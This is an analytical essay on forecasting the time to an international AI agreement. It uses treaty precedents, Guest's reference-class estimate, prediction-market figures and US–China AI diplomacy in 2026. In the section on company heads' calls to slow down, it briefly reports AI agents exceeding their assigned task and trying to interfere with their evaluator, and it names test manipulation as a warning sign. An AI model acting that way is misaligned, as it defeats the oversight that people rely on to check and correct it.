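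AI meets some of the other conditions for fast agreement. The US and its allies dominate the supply of advanced chips, so they could refuse to sell chips to countries outside an agreement, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade in CFCs with outsiders. That would give smaller countries a strong reason to join. It would work less well on China, which already faces restrictions on chips and is trying to make its own.

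The naval treaty was possible mainly because battleships were a pure expense, so Britain and the US both saved money by building fewer. That condition is mostly missing for AI, which is expected to bring large profits. Governments would have to believe that the AI race was costing them more than it could bring in, or putting them in danger, before they saw a benefit in restraint.

Verification is probably the most important difference. None of the three fast agreements relied on regular foreign inspections. A navy could hardly hide a battleship, and members of the ozone and landmine treaties mainly report on themselves. Biological weapons were much easier to hide, and the attempt to set up inspections for them failed. Limits on AI training would probably need checks on data centres whose owners want to protect their secrets, so they are more like limits on biological weapons than like the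 fast agreements.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) looks for lessons for AI in agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls. It compares each arrangement's purpose, powers and structure, and how members broke the rules. The lessons concern robust verification, effective enforcement, incentives to join, the balance of power between nations, and the conflict between transparency and security. The fast agreements avoided several of these problems rather than solving them. An AI agreement that solved them all would be valuable but would probably take a long time to negotiate.

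Wasil and colleagues also stress the need to adapt to rapid technological change, and the Montreal Protocol has a procedure for doing this faster. If its members fail to reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds everyone without a new round of ratification. Governments could use the same method to start with a modest limit on AI and strengthen it as the technology changed. But the US and China would have to accept that other countries might outvote them, and in the CCW the US has just used the consensus rule to block a treaty mandate that most governments wanted.

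## Estimating the time to an AI agreement from several reference classes

The most detailed attempt to estimate the time to an AI agreement from past treaties is probably *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, which Oliver Guest wrote in 2023 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He estimated that, once several hard things had happened, the US and China would take about four years to sign an agreement on dangerous AI training runs.

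Guest wrote a few months after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and warned that his claims about the politics of AI might soon look out of date. His numbers are a 2023 forecast, but the method is still useful.

### What Guest was forecasting

Guest had in mind a strict agreement that would ban governments and companies from training runs likely to produce powerful AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend. Nobody can measure that likelihood directly, so the rules would use proxies such as the size of the run. Verification would involve on-site inspections and mechanisms built into chips, and members might also have to stop selling advanced chips to countries outside the agreement. The agreement could be less formal than a treaty, and Guest thought there was at least a 40% chance that such an agreement would begin that way.

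Guest expected such an agreement to be out of reach until a "risk awareness moment" had made extreme measures possible, meaning measures that were previously politically unthinkable or that are very costly. Officials and the public can have these moments at different times, and some groups may never have one. He preferred the term to "warning shot" because it doesn't specify what causes the concern or how suddenly it grows.

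He estimated a roughly 90% chance that the agreement would need a risk awareness moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and a roughly 60% chance that it would also need one among the public. One worried government might be enough, because it could offer the other something in return for joining.

Risk awareness moments are hard to date. The one for nuclear weapons was easy to place in 1945, but concern about AI has grown unevenly. The American public has become more worried and some company leaders want a slowdown, but the American and Chinese presidents have seemed uninterested. One forecaster could reasonably say that the American public has had its moment, and another could say that nobody has. Anyone who uses the concept should decide in advance what would count, such as both presidents publicly supporting a limit on training runs.

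The four-year estimate also depends on what happens after the risk awareness moment. Guest assumed that policy elites and the public in both countries had become alarmed, and that advocates were pushing hard for the agreement, with at least ten people working on it full time. He estimated a 60% chance that the US and some of its allies would agree informally on what they wanted from China, and a 70% chance that serious talks with China would begin if they did. Multiplying these gives a 42% chance of both, which he rounded to 40%.

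Guest defined serious talks as those in which both sides are so eager for an agreement that they would eventually reach one unless a catastrophe came first. This definition excludes negotiations that begin and then break down, so those must all fall in the other 60%. His figure of four years therefore describes only the successful cases.

Guest gave a 90% interval of two to eight years and imagined a roughly lognormal distribution, a common shape for durations, with a long tail of slow cases. Together with a median of four years, that is enough to work out the chance of a signed agreement by any given year:

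| Years after the risk awareness moment | Chance of signature if serious talks happen | Chance of signature overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 83% | 33% |
| 8 | 95% | 38% |

The last column is the middle one multiplied by 0.4. Guest's numbers imply a 20% chance of an agreement four years after governments become alarmed, not the even chance that the "four years" alone might suggest. They never imply more than about 40%, however long we wait, but they don't include talks that might begin later for some other reason.

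### The five classes

Guest took the outside view first, using five reference classes. He gave each one a weight according to how relevant he thought it was:

| Reference class | Weight | Mean years | Timed from | Timed to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bilateral nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | Start of formal talks | Signature |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | Start of formal talks | Signature |
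| Safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | Country joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Entry into force |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | First written proposal | Signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | First written proposal | Signature |

The second class contains only three agreements: SALT I, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a category of American and Soviet missiles. Safeguards agreements let the IAEA inspect members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Guest left out poorer countries because they are less able to build a bomb. The last two classes come from Simonelli's dataset of treaty negotiations.

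To get the average, we multiply each mean by its weight and add the results:

**0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2 = 4.54 years**

Guest rounded this to 4.5 years and then used the inside view to lower it to four. He expected faster talks mainly because frightened leaders would be unusually motivated. He also thought that language models might help negotiators find compromises, and that advocates could prepare some of the work in advance. But other factors could slow the talks. AI is somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons, governments make fewer agreements than they did during the Cold War, and leaders might delay on purpose while they learned which restrictions would work.

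The adjustment is even smaller than it looks, because the mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median. With Guest's interval, a median of four years corresponds to a mean of about 4.4, which is nearly the mean he started with. Flyvbjerg recommends roughly this when the evidence for an exception is weak, but with so small an adjustment, the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of classes.

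Guest also moved the starting point. The average roughly measures the time from the opening of talks, while his final estimate counts from the risk awareness moment, which he expected to come a matter of months earlier. The nuclear record supports that expectation. The US presented the Baruch Plan ten months after Hiroshima, and officials were drafting the first Chernobyl conventions within months of the accident. Hiroshima gives more reason to doubt the 40% figure than the four-year figure.

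### How far the answer depends on the choice of classes

Four of the five means lie between 2.9 and 3.9 years, so it hardly matters how a forecaster divides the weight among them. The safeguards class is different. It has a fifth of the weight but contributes 1.88 of the 4.54 years, or about 41% of the total. The table shows what happens to the average when we change the classes or their weights:

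| Choice | Weighted average |
| --- | --- |
| Guest's weights | 4.5 years |
| Equal weights for all five classes | 4.6 years |
| Without the safeguards class | 3.3 years |
| Without any one of the other classes | 4.7 to 5.1 years |
| Only the two classes timed from formal talks to signature | 3.7 years |
| 20% weight for climate, timed at 27 years | 9.0 years |
| 20% weight for climate, timed at 2.7 years | 4.2 years |

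We remove a class by subtracting its contribution and dividing by the remaining weight. Without the safeguards class, the estimate is (4.54 − 1.88) ÷ 0.8 = 3.3 years.

I would keep the safeguards class but give it a weight of about 10%, which brings the average down to 3.9 years. It is the only class made up entirely of inspection agreements, and inspections would probably be the hardest part of an AI agreement. But the countries in this class had already accepted inspections in principle when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA has had a model text for them to follow since the early 1970s. Much of the 9.4 years may therefore reflect a lack of urgency rather than hard bargaining, whereas Guest assumes an AI negotiation would be urgent. The 9.4 years also include ratification, which the figures for the other four classes leave out.

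The two climate rows use the same treaties and the same 20% weight, but their averages differ by almost five years because they measure different periods. One uses the 27 years from the founding of the IPCC to the Paris Agreement. With Guest's five classes scaled down to share the other 80%, its average is 0.8 × 4.54 + 0.2 × 27 = 9.0 years. The other uses 2.7 years, the average time from mandate to adoption for the three climate treaties.

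Nine years is not a meaningful estimate, because it mixes the history of a whole regime with the length of single negotiations. The 27 years for climate include long periods with no talks on a new agreement, while Guest's nuclear classes leave out such periods. If we timed nuclear weapons the same way, we would count the 23 years from Hiroshima to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the average of the two would be 25 years. That estimate would be consistent, but it would measure how long the world takes to go from a recognised danger to a nearly universal agreement.

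We should worry about the long periods without talks, but adding a fifth of their length to an average of negotiating times doesn't tell us how long they will last for AI. It is better to estimate the wait before serious talks and the length of the talks separately.

### Weaknesses of the estimate

Guest acknowledged several problems, including that his classes overlap. SALT I is in both of the first two classes, and the fifth class is contained in the fourth. The same agreement can therefore count twice, which makes the evidence look more plentiful and consistent than it is. In his combined distribution, 90% of the outcomes fell between 2.1 and 9.4 years, but he warned against taking that range literally because the calculation treated the classes as independent. He tried to use his judgement to allow for this.

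He also noted that the data leave out progress that governments make before formal talks begin. This omission matters a lot for a case like the Arms Trade Treaty, where most of the time passed before the negotiating conference opened, but less for an agreement that follows a risk awareness moment, if Guest is right that talks would start within months.

The classes also have different start and end points. Guest described the 4.5 years as the time from formal talks to signature, but only the first two classes, with 30% of the weight, measure exactly that. The two multilateral classes are counted from the first written proposal, which should make them look slower by comparison, yet they are still the fastest in the table. Timing all the classes the same way would therefore probably lower the average slightly.

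The most serious weakness is that all five means describe agreements that governments completed. Guest sensibly dealt with failure separately, through the 40% chance of serious talks. But he found no good dataset on how often proposed agreements succeed, so the 40% comes from his own judgement. Lowering both of the probabilities behind it by 15 percentage points would give 25%, and raising both by 15 points would give 64%. That range affects the overall forecast more than whether talks last three years or five.

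Guest's upper limit also seems too low. His distribution gives only about a 3% chance that serious talks would take nine years or more, but START I took nine years. An AI agreement with intrusive inspections would be at least as new to both sides as START I was, so an upper limit of about twelve years would be safer. The lower limit of two years looks reasonable, because New START took less than a year but its negotiators could reuse an existing inspection system.

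He was optimistic about what would happen after signature, giving a 70% chance that the agreement would be in force or mostly followed within six months. That is plausible for a bilateral agreement. SALT I entered into force in under five months and New START in ten. Multilateral treaties typically take longer, and a treaty that needed the US Senate's approval might never enter into force.

### Newer forecasts

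The closest newer forecast to Guest's comes from Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of volunteers. One of its questions is whether the US and China will sign any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. The forecasts have fallen considerably:

| Signed before | Before 2025 (19 forecasters) | 2025 (26 forecasters) | June 2026 (31 forecasters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 35% | 26% | 12% |
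| 2035 | 59% | 40% | 36% |
| 2040 | 71% | 50% | 45% |

The earliest figures are from Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, and those for 2025 are from a collection of questions called Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. The latest appear in the list of related questions under Metaculus' *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?*

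The 2030 forecast fell partly because the deadline got closer. If the yearly chance of an agreement were constant, a 35% forecast with five or six years left would have fallen to about 25% by June 2026. The actual forecast was half that, so the forecasters also seem to have become more pessimistic. But the groups are small and their members may have changed, so a few new people could account for much of the difference.

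The latest figures also imply that the yearly chance of a first treaty rises and then falls, from about 4% up to 2030 to about 6% in the early 2030s and 3% after 2035. The forecasters may expect the best opportunity to come once AI is more alarming but before one side has won or lost control, though it is easy to read too much into the answers of 31 people.

Guest's numbers are close to these. If a risk awareness moment happened on 1 January 2027, Guest's numbers would imply a 10% chance of signature before 2030 and 38% before 2035, compared with 12% and 36% on Metaculus. The match is partly a coincidence. Guest's forecast is for a much stricter agreement and depends on a risk awareness moment that may not happen in 2027 or ever, while the Metaculus volunteers could count a treaty that only monitors AI development.

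Forecasts depend heavily on how strict the agreement is. In the same list, 110 forecasters gave a 5% chance that the US and China would sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence before 2030, while 87 forecasters gave a 47% chance that an international agency to oversee transformative AI would exist by then. An agency such as the IAEA can exist without limiting what the leading powers do.

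Signing a treaty is also easier than joining it. Metaculus forecasts from 2025 put the chance that both countries would be party to an AI treaty at 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035, a little under two-thirds of the chance that they would have signed one. Given the US Senate's record on treaties, the real gap may be larger.

Traders in Manifold's play-money market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* put the chance of an enforced moratorium by the end of 2033 at 23%. Only nine people had traded, so this is very weak evidence. The estimate also looks high compared with the 36% chance of any US–China treaty before 2035.

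Expert surveys are less useful for estimating a date. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports on 362 responses collected by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, between April and June 2026. The experts rated how coherent AI governance would be in 2035, on a scale where the top score meant that all major countries followed common, enforced rules. More than 80% gave a score below 50, and the average was 32. Asked what would lead to a binding multilateral agreement, they most often chose a deal between the US and China. A narrow deal between those two countries could exist in a world that still scored 32, so the survey is evidence against a comprehensive regime by 2035 but is of little use for predicting the agreement Guest had in mind. The respondents were also mostly North American, and only 39% considered themselves familiar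 with technical developments in AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public. One is the chance that a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. A government can do that alone, so this is a forecast of national regulation, not of a treaty. But for many questions the panel considered specific scenarios for AI progress, and treaty forecasts would be more useful if forecasters did the same for them.

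In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Days earlier, in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) had judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation. By 17 November, neither government had explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These steps are progress towards an exchange of warnings, but they aren't the serious talks that Guest described, so a forecaster shouldn't start the four years from September 2026.

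### How to make and check an estimate

A reader can make a similar estimate in an afternoon:

1. Write down which countries must agree, what they must accept, and which events start and finish the interval.
2. Choose several reference classes before looking up how long their members took, and write down why each one should resemble AI.
3. Time every case between the same two events. Include talks that failed or are unfinished, with the years governments have spent on them so far.
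4. Estimate separately how long it will take for serious talks to begin, how likely they are to succeed, and how long they will last if they do.
5. Take a weighted average of the classes, then leave out each class in turn. If one class changes the answer a lot, decide whether it deserves that much influence.
6. Adjust for what is different about AI, giving each adjustment in years or percentage points so that others can disagree with it.
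7. Compare the result with other forecasts of the same kind of agreement, and choose a date on which to revise it.

Redoing other people's arithmetic also helps. Guest's table at first listed the longest time in each class instead of the mean, an error he later corrected. Multiplying the original figures by the weights would have given well over 4.5 years and revealed the mistake.

To see how the fourth step works, suppose that risk awareness moments arrive at a yearly rate of 10%, an invented figure, and take Guest's 40% and four years as given. For a signature within ten years, the moment has to come within roughly the first six. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%, and multiplying by 0.4 gives an 18% chance of an agreement. The next table changes one input at a time:

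| Change | Chance of signature within ten years |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18% |
| Talks take two years instead of four | 22% |
| Talks take eight years instead of four | 7% |
| The chance of successful talks is 20% instead of 40% | 9% |
| The yearly rate of risk awareness moments is 20% instead of 10% | 28% |

In this example, cutting the talks from four years to two adds only four percentage points, while doubling the rate of risk awareness moments adds ten. Past negotiating times are the best data a forecaster has, but they cover only one of the three inputs.

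## What the record of AI governance since 2023 adds

AI governance now has a short record, so forecasters no longer have to rely entirely on other technologies. Since 2023, governments have produced laws, declarations, a regional treaty and two new UN bodies, but the US and China have not agreed on any binding limit on AI development.

### The record

The table shows how long each of these measures took from a proposal, a mandate or the opening of talks to adoption or signature, much as the earlier tables did for climate and nuclear agreements.

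| Measure | Start | Adopted, signed or agreed | Time taken | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | European Commission proposes it, 21 April 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 3.1 years | In force since 1 August 2024 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Talks open, April 2022 | 5 September 2024 | 2.4 years | Needs five ratifications, had none after a year |
| Bletchley Declaration | UK announces the summit, 7 June 2023 | 1 November 2023 | 5 months | Not binding |
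| Paris summit declaration | France agrees to host, November 2023 | 11 February 2025 | 1.3 years | Not binding, and the US and UK did not sign |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | UN members ask for them, September 2024 | 26 August 2025 | 11 months | First report and first meeting, July 2026 |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | US proposes it, 20 September 2026 | 25 September 2026 | 5 days | No public word on staffing by 17 November |

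The EU AI Act is the strictest measure in the table, but it is a law, not a treaty. The EU could pass it by majority vote, so no single member had a veto. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most powerful models, including American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. With the full delay, they would apply 6.6 years after the Act was first proposed, instead of 5.3.

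The Bletchley summit in England produced a declaration quickly because it committed countries to very little. The 28 countries that signed, including the US and China, recognised that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they accepted no limits. About sixty countries, including China, signed the Paris declaration fifteen months later, but it had less support from the leading AI powers because the US and the UK did not sign.

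The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened its AI convention to other states, and the US signed on the first day. The convention requires countries that join to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it lets each choose how to apply this to private companies and exempts national security. It can't enter into force until five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. None ratified it in the first year, which was not unusually slow, since treaties outside intellectual property typically take almost two years to enter into force.

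UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in 2023. The next year all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which called for a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 and appointed the panel's forty members in February 2026, with the US voting against. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that delegations from 163 countries came to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel's first report was meant to give them shared evidence.

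Neither UN body can make rules. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the bodies' creation, told Stokel-Walker that governments can review the bodies' powers only in 2027 or 2028. Member states can propose a General Assembly resolution on AI at any time, as the US and China both did in 2024.

### Compared with climate

AI governance looks fast next to climate governance if we count from Bletchley. The first World Climate Conference expressed concern in 1979, and UN agencies founded the IPCC nine years later. The AI panel was created less than two years after Bletchley. It reported within a year, while the IPCC took about two.

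But people had been warning about AI long before Bletchley. In January 2015 thousands of people, including many AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for work to keep AI safe and beneficial. The AI panel came more than ten years after that letter, a slightly longer gap than the one between the 1979 climate conference and the climate panel. That conference was a meeting of experts convened by a UN agency, so it falls somewhere between an open letter and a summit of governments. Whether AI governance is moving faster than climate governance therefore depends a lot on which warning we count from.

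The Council of Europe took 2.1 years from its first meeting to an approved text for its AI convention. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change took only 1.3 years, with more than twice as many governments taking part. The comparison is reasonable because both texts set out general duties without numerical limits.

AI also lacks the negotiating mandate that climate diplomacy had at a similar stage. The UN General Assembly opened climate treaty talks in 1990, the same year as the IPCC's first report. The AI panel's first report has so far been followed by a request from the secretary-general, which doesn't oblige any government to negotiate.

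### Company heads ask to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea, though Stokel-Walker notes that they did not help work out the details. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta still wanted to continue at full speed.

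Amodei had two main reasons, as Wagman (2026) explains in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. AI was doing more and more of the development of AI, and in a recent incident AI agents had gone beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. He proposed action inside companies, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. Wagman thinks the last step is by far the hardest, but the first two may not work without it, because American companies that slowed down alone could let China take the lead.

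Wagman wants governments to agree in advance on warning signs that would oblige developers to slow or pause particular work, rather than negotiate how fast AI should develop. These might include AI doing much more AI research on its own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in computing power used. Neither government would have to accept the other's views on privacy or censorship, since both would lose if a system escaped control.

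This would probably be easier to agree on than a permanent speed limit, but inspection would still be a problem. Most of the warning signs would appear first inside a company, and a government that wanted to continue could dispute whether they had appeared. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims for a high enough chance of detection, and serious enough consequences for cheating, that governments prefer to comply.

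Wagman used to chair a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering without a treaty. Seven leading economies founded the task force in July 1989, and it published its first forty recommendations the following year. Forecasters rarely mention it as a precedent for AI, but it suggests that governments can sometimes create demanding rules quickly when they don't need a treaty. But the founders largely agreed on the aim, and none was giving up a strategic advantage.

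The first official response to the company heads was a voluntary agreement, which executives signed in September after President Trump brought them together. The Brussels Times describes it as mainly about self-regulation. Altman was also due to brief the UN Security Council that month on what AI means for international security. Oweke expected this to increase contact between AI companies and the UN, but not to materially change what the UN does, at least in the short run. Persuading the US government to give the UN a larger role would be "an extremely uphill task".

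### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Talks moved faster in September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The talks left out controls on chip exports, the subject on which the two countries were furthest apart. Around the same time, officials held what *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls the countries' first AI dialogue, although other American and Chinese officials had met on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

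On 24 September, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted Trump as wanting to leave the subject "exactly where it is", which he said was China's position too. The White House announced the incident channel and a continuing dialogue the next day, so a forecaster who relied on the president's public statements would have missed the agreement.

The agreement between China and the US was still small. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), some experts valued these steps because they created working groups that could keep problems from escalating.

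*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". Super intelligence, or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not necessarily about the superintelligence that campaigners want to ban. Forecasters who don't check which meaning is intended could misjudge whether a prediction has come true.

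The hotline between Washington and Moscow, a teleprinter link for written messages, is a useful comparison for the US-China channel for AI incidents. The US and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and had the line working ten weeks later. The US and China went from a proposal to an agreement on AI incidents in only five days, without a crisis between them, but almost eight weeks later they had still not explained publicly how the channel would work. It is much less certain that the AI case was faster if we measure the time to a working channel.

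The presidents held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days earlier the US had announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

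On the same day, Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) that the US opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's official account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reported that two days before, the Chinese diplomat who chairs APEC's senior officials had spoken of an "important consensus" on AI.

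Bessent gave the most concrete account of what Shenzhen achieved. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

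The Shenzhen understanding had a partial precedent in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control", since a person who approves a list of targets drawn up by a machine is involved. Getting from the first statement to the second took two years and a change of US president, and neither limits how powerful AI systems may become.

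### The Paris Call and the request for a framework

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Unusually, companies signed alongside governments, which could save time if the companies change their practices before any law requires it.

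Two weeks later, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mostly urged investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, which also want access to computing power. As in the climate talks, many governments are likely to ask for help with development in return for supporting a global agreement.

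Guterres suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He took the proposal to the Security Council on 24 November, where he asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

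A year would be enough for a declaration or a new UN body, since the Bletchley Declaration took five months and the UN scientific panel took eleven. A binding treaty within a year would be exceptionally fast. The Montreal Protocol took nine months and New START took eleven, but in each case the governments had already decided to negotiate and had an earlier agreement to build on.

Guterres's last deadline is not an encouraging precedent either. He wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and governments have not yet agreed to negotiate one. Climate negotiators met most of their deadlines, but they had set those deadlines themselves. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the new date.

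### How much three years without a binding agreement should count

We can work out how much the absence of a binding US–China agreement should change a forecast. Take two hypotheses, one in which the median wait for such an agreement is 4 years and another in which it is 20. If the yearly rate of agreement is constant:

**chance of no agreement after *t* years = 0.5^(*t* ÷ median wait)**

Three years have passed since Bletchley. If the median time to an agreement is 4 years, the chance of having none by now was 0.5^(3/4), or 59%. If the median is 20 years, it was 0.5^(3/20), or 90%. The ratio of these chances is about 1.5, so by Bayes' rule, someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely in 2023 should now give the slow one a probability of about 60%.

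That is a modest change, and it shrinks if the wait began later:

| Starting event | Years to December 2026 | No agreement, if the median is 4 years | No agreement, if the median is 20 years | Evidence for the slow hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | about 3 | 59% | 90% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | 1.8 | 73% | 94% | 1.3 to 1 |
| Company heads' call, September 2026 | 0.2 | 97% | 99% | 1.03 to 1 |

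Dividing the two formulas gives 2^(*t* ÷ 5), so the evidence for the slow hypothesis doubles with every five years of waiting. If we count from Bletchley, the ratio will be 2 to 1 in late 2028 and 4 to 1 in late 2033.

This result depends on the assumption of a constant rate. Guest's distribution puts few agreements in the early years, so it gives a 75% chance of no signature after three years. A slow hypothesis with the same shape and a median of 20 years makes that outcome almost certain, so the evidence favors the slow hypothesis by only about 1.3 to 1. If there is still no agreement after six years, the ratio would rise to about 6 to 1, because Guest's distribution gives that outcome only a 17% chance. On this view, the three years since Bletchley provide little evidence and the next three will provide much more, if Bletchley is the right starting point. Guest would start from a risk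 awareness moment, which may not have happened yet.

The choice of finishing event can even reverse the result. Suppose someone had been waiting for any formal US–China arrangement to exchange warnings about AI. The two governments announced one within three years of Bletchley. The chance of that was 41% if the median wait was 4 years and 10% if it was 20, so the announcement is evidence of about 4 to 1 for the fast hypothesis. The two results are compatible because one concerns binding limits and the other an exchange of warnings. But anyone who chose this finishing event only after the announcement has picked a success in hindsight and should discount the 4 to 1 heavily.

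### The optimistic and pessimistic readings

On the optimistic reading, governments have moved quickly on a technology that few of them discussed before late 2022. The Bletchley summit took place less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. The US and China have kept talking despite disputes over chips and trade, and several of the people with the most to gain from a race have asked for it to slow down.

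Some supporters of regulation also argue that existing laws show AI can be regulated. The EU, China, South Korea and Japan have all passed AI laws or binding rules. China's binding rules cover generative AI and the labelling of what AI produces, even though Americans often object that regulation would let China win. These supporters also point out that rival powers made nuclear treaties at the height of the Cold War, when relations were worse than they are between Washington and Beijing today. They conclude that claims that AI can't be regulated mostly reflect American politics, and that researchers who now ask for voluntary standards instead of laws gave up too early.

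National AI laws show that countries can regulate AI despite competition with China, but they are weaker evidence about a treaty. Governments licensed nuclear reactors for almost forty years before they agreed on a safety convention, so we would expect national AI laws whether a treaty is near or far off. The laws also differ greatly in strictness. Japan's, for example, mainly promotes AI and sets no fines. None of them caps the capabilities of advanced systems. The laws matter to a forecast mainly because they create regulators and reporting duties, which governments would need before they could promise each other anything about their companies.

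On the pessimistic reading, governments have agreed quickly only when they had to give up nothing. The US and China have both accepted voluntary measures, but none of the binding ones includes both countries. Three days after the White House announced the dialogue, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (Bremmer, 2026) that the two countries seemed to be heading for confrontation on AI instead of cooperation. The chip restrictions before the Shenzhen meeting fit his view, although the US and the Soviet Union also kept competing while they negotiated.

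The pessimistic reading is the better guide to binding limits in the next few years, mainly because of the American position rather than the time that has passed. In Shenzhen, Trump spoke about SI and said of strong regulation, "I won't allow that". His statement is much better evidence about the period until his term ends in January 2029 than a ratio of 1.5 to 1. His public position in September changed little about the incident channel, which a president can set up quietly, unlike inspections of American data centres.

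The American position on AI agreements could change again, just as China's position on climate changed. In 2024 the US sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI and signed the Council of Europe convention. In 2025 it refused to sign the Paris declaration, and in 2026 it voted against appointing the members of the UN panel. It therefore makes sense for a forecaster to use a low yearly rate of agreement until early 2029 and a higher, much less certain rate after that.

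## Whether agreement at past speeds would come in time

We can't judge whether agreement would be too slow without a deadline, which the argument from slow precedents usually assumes. A low chance of agreement before 2029 would matter little if governments had until 2060, but a great deal if they had until 2030.

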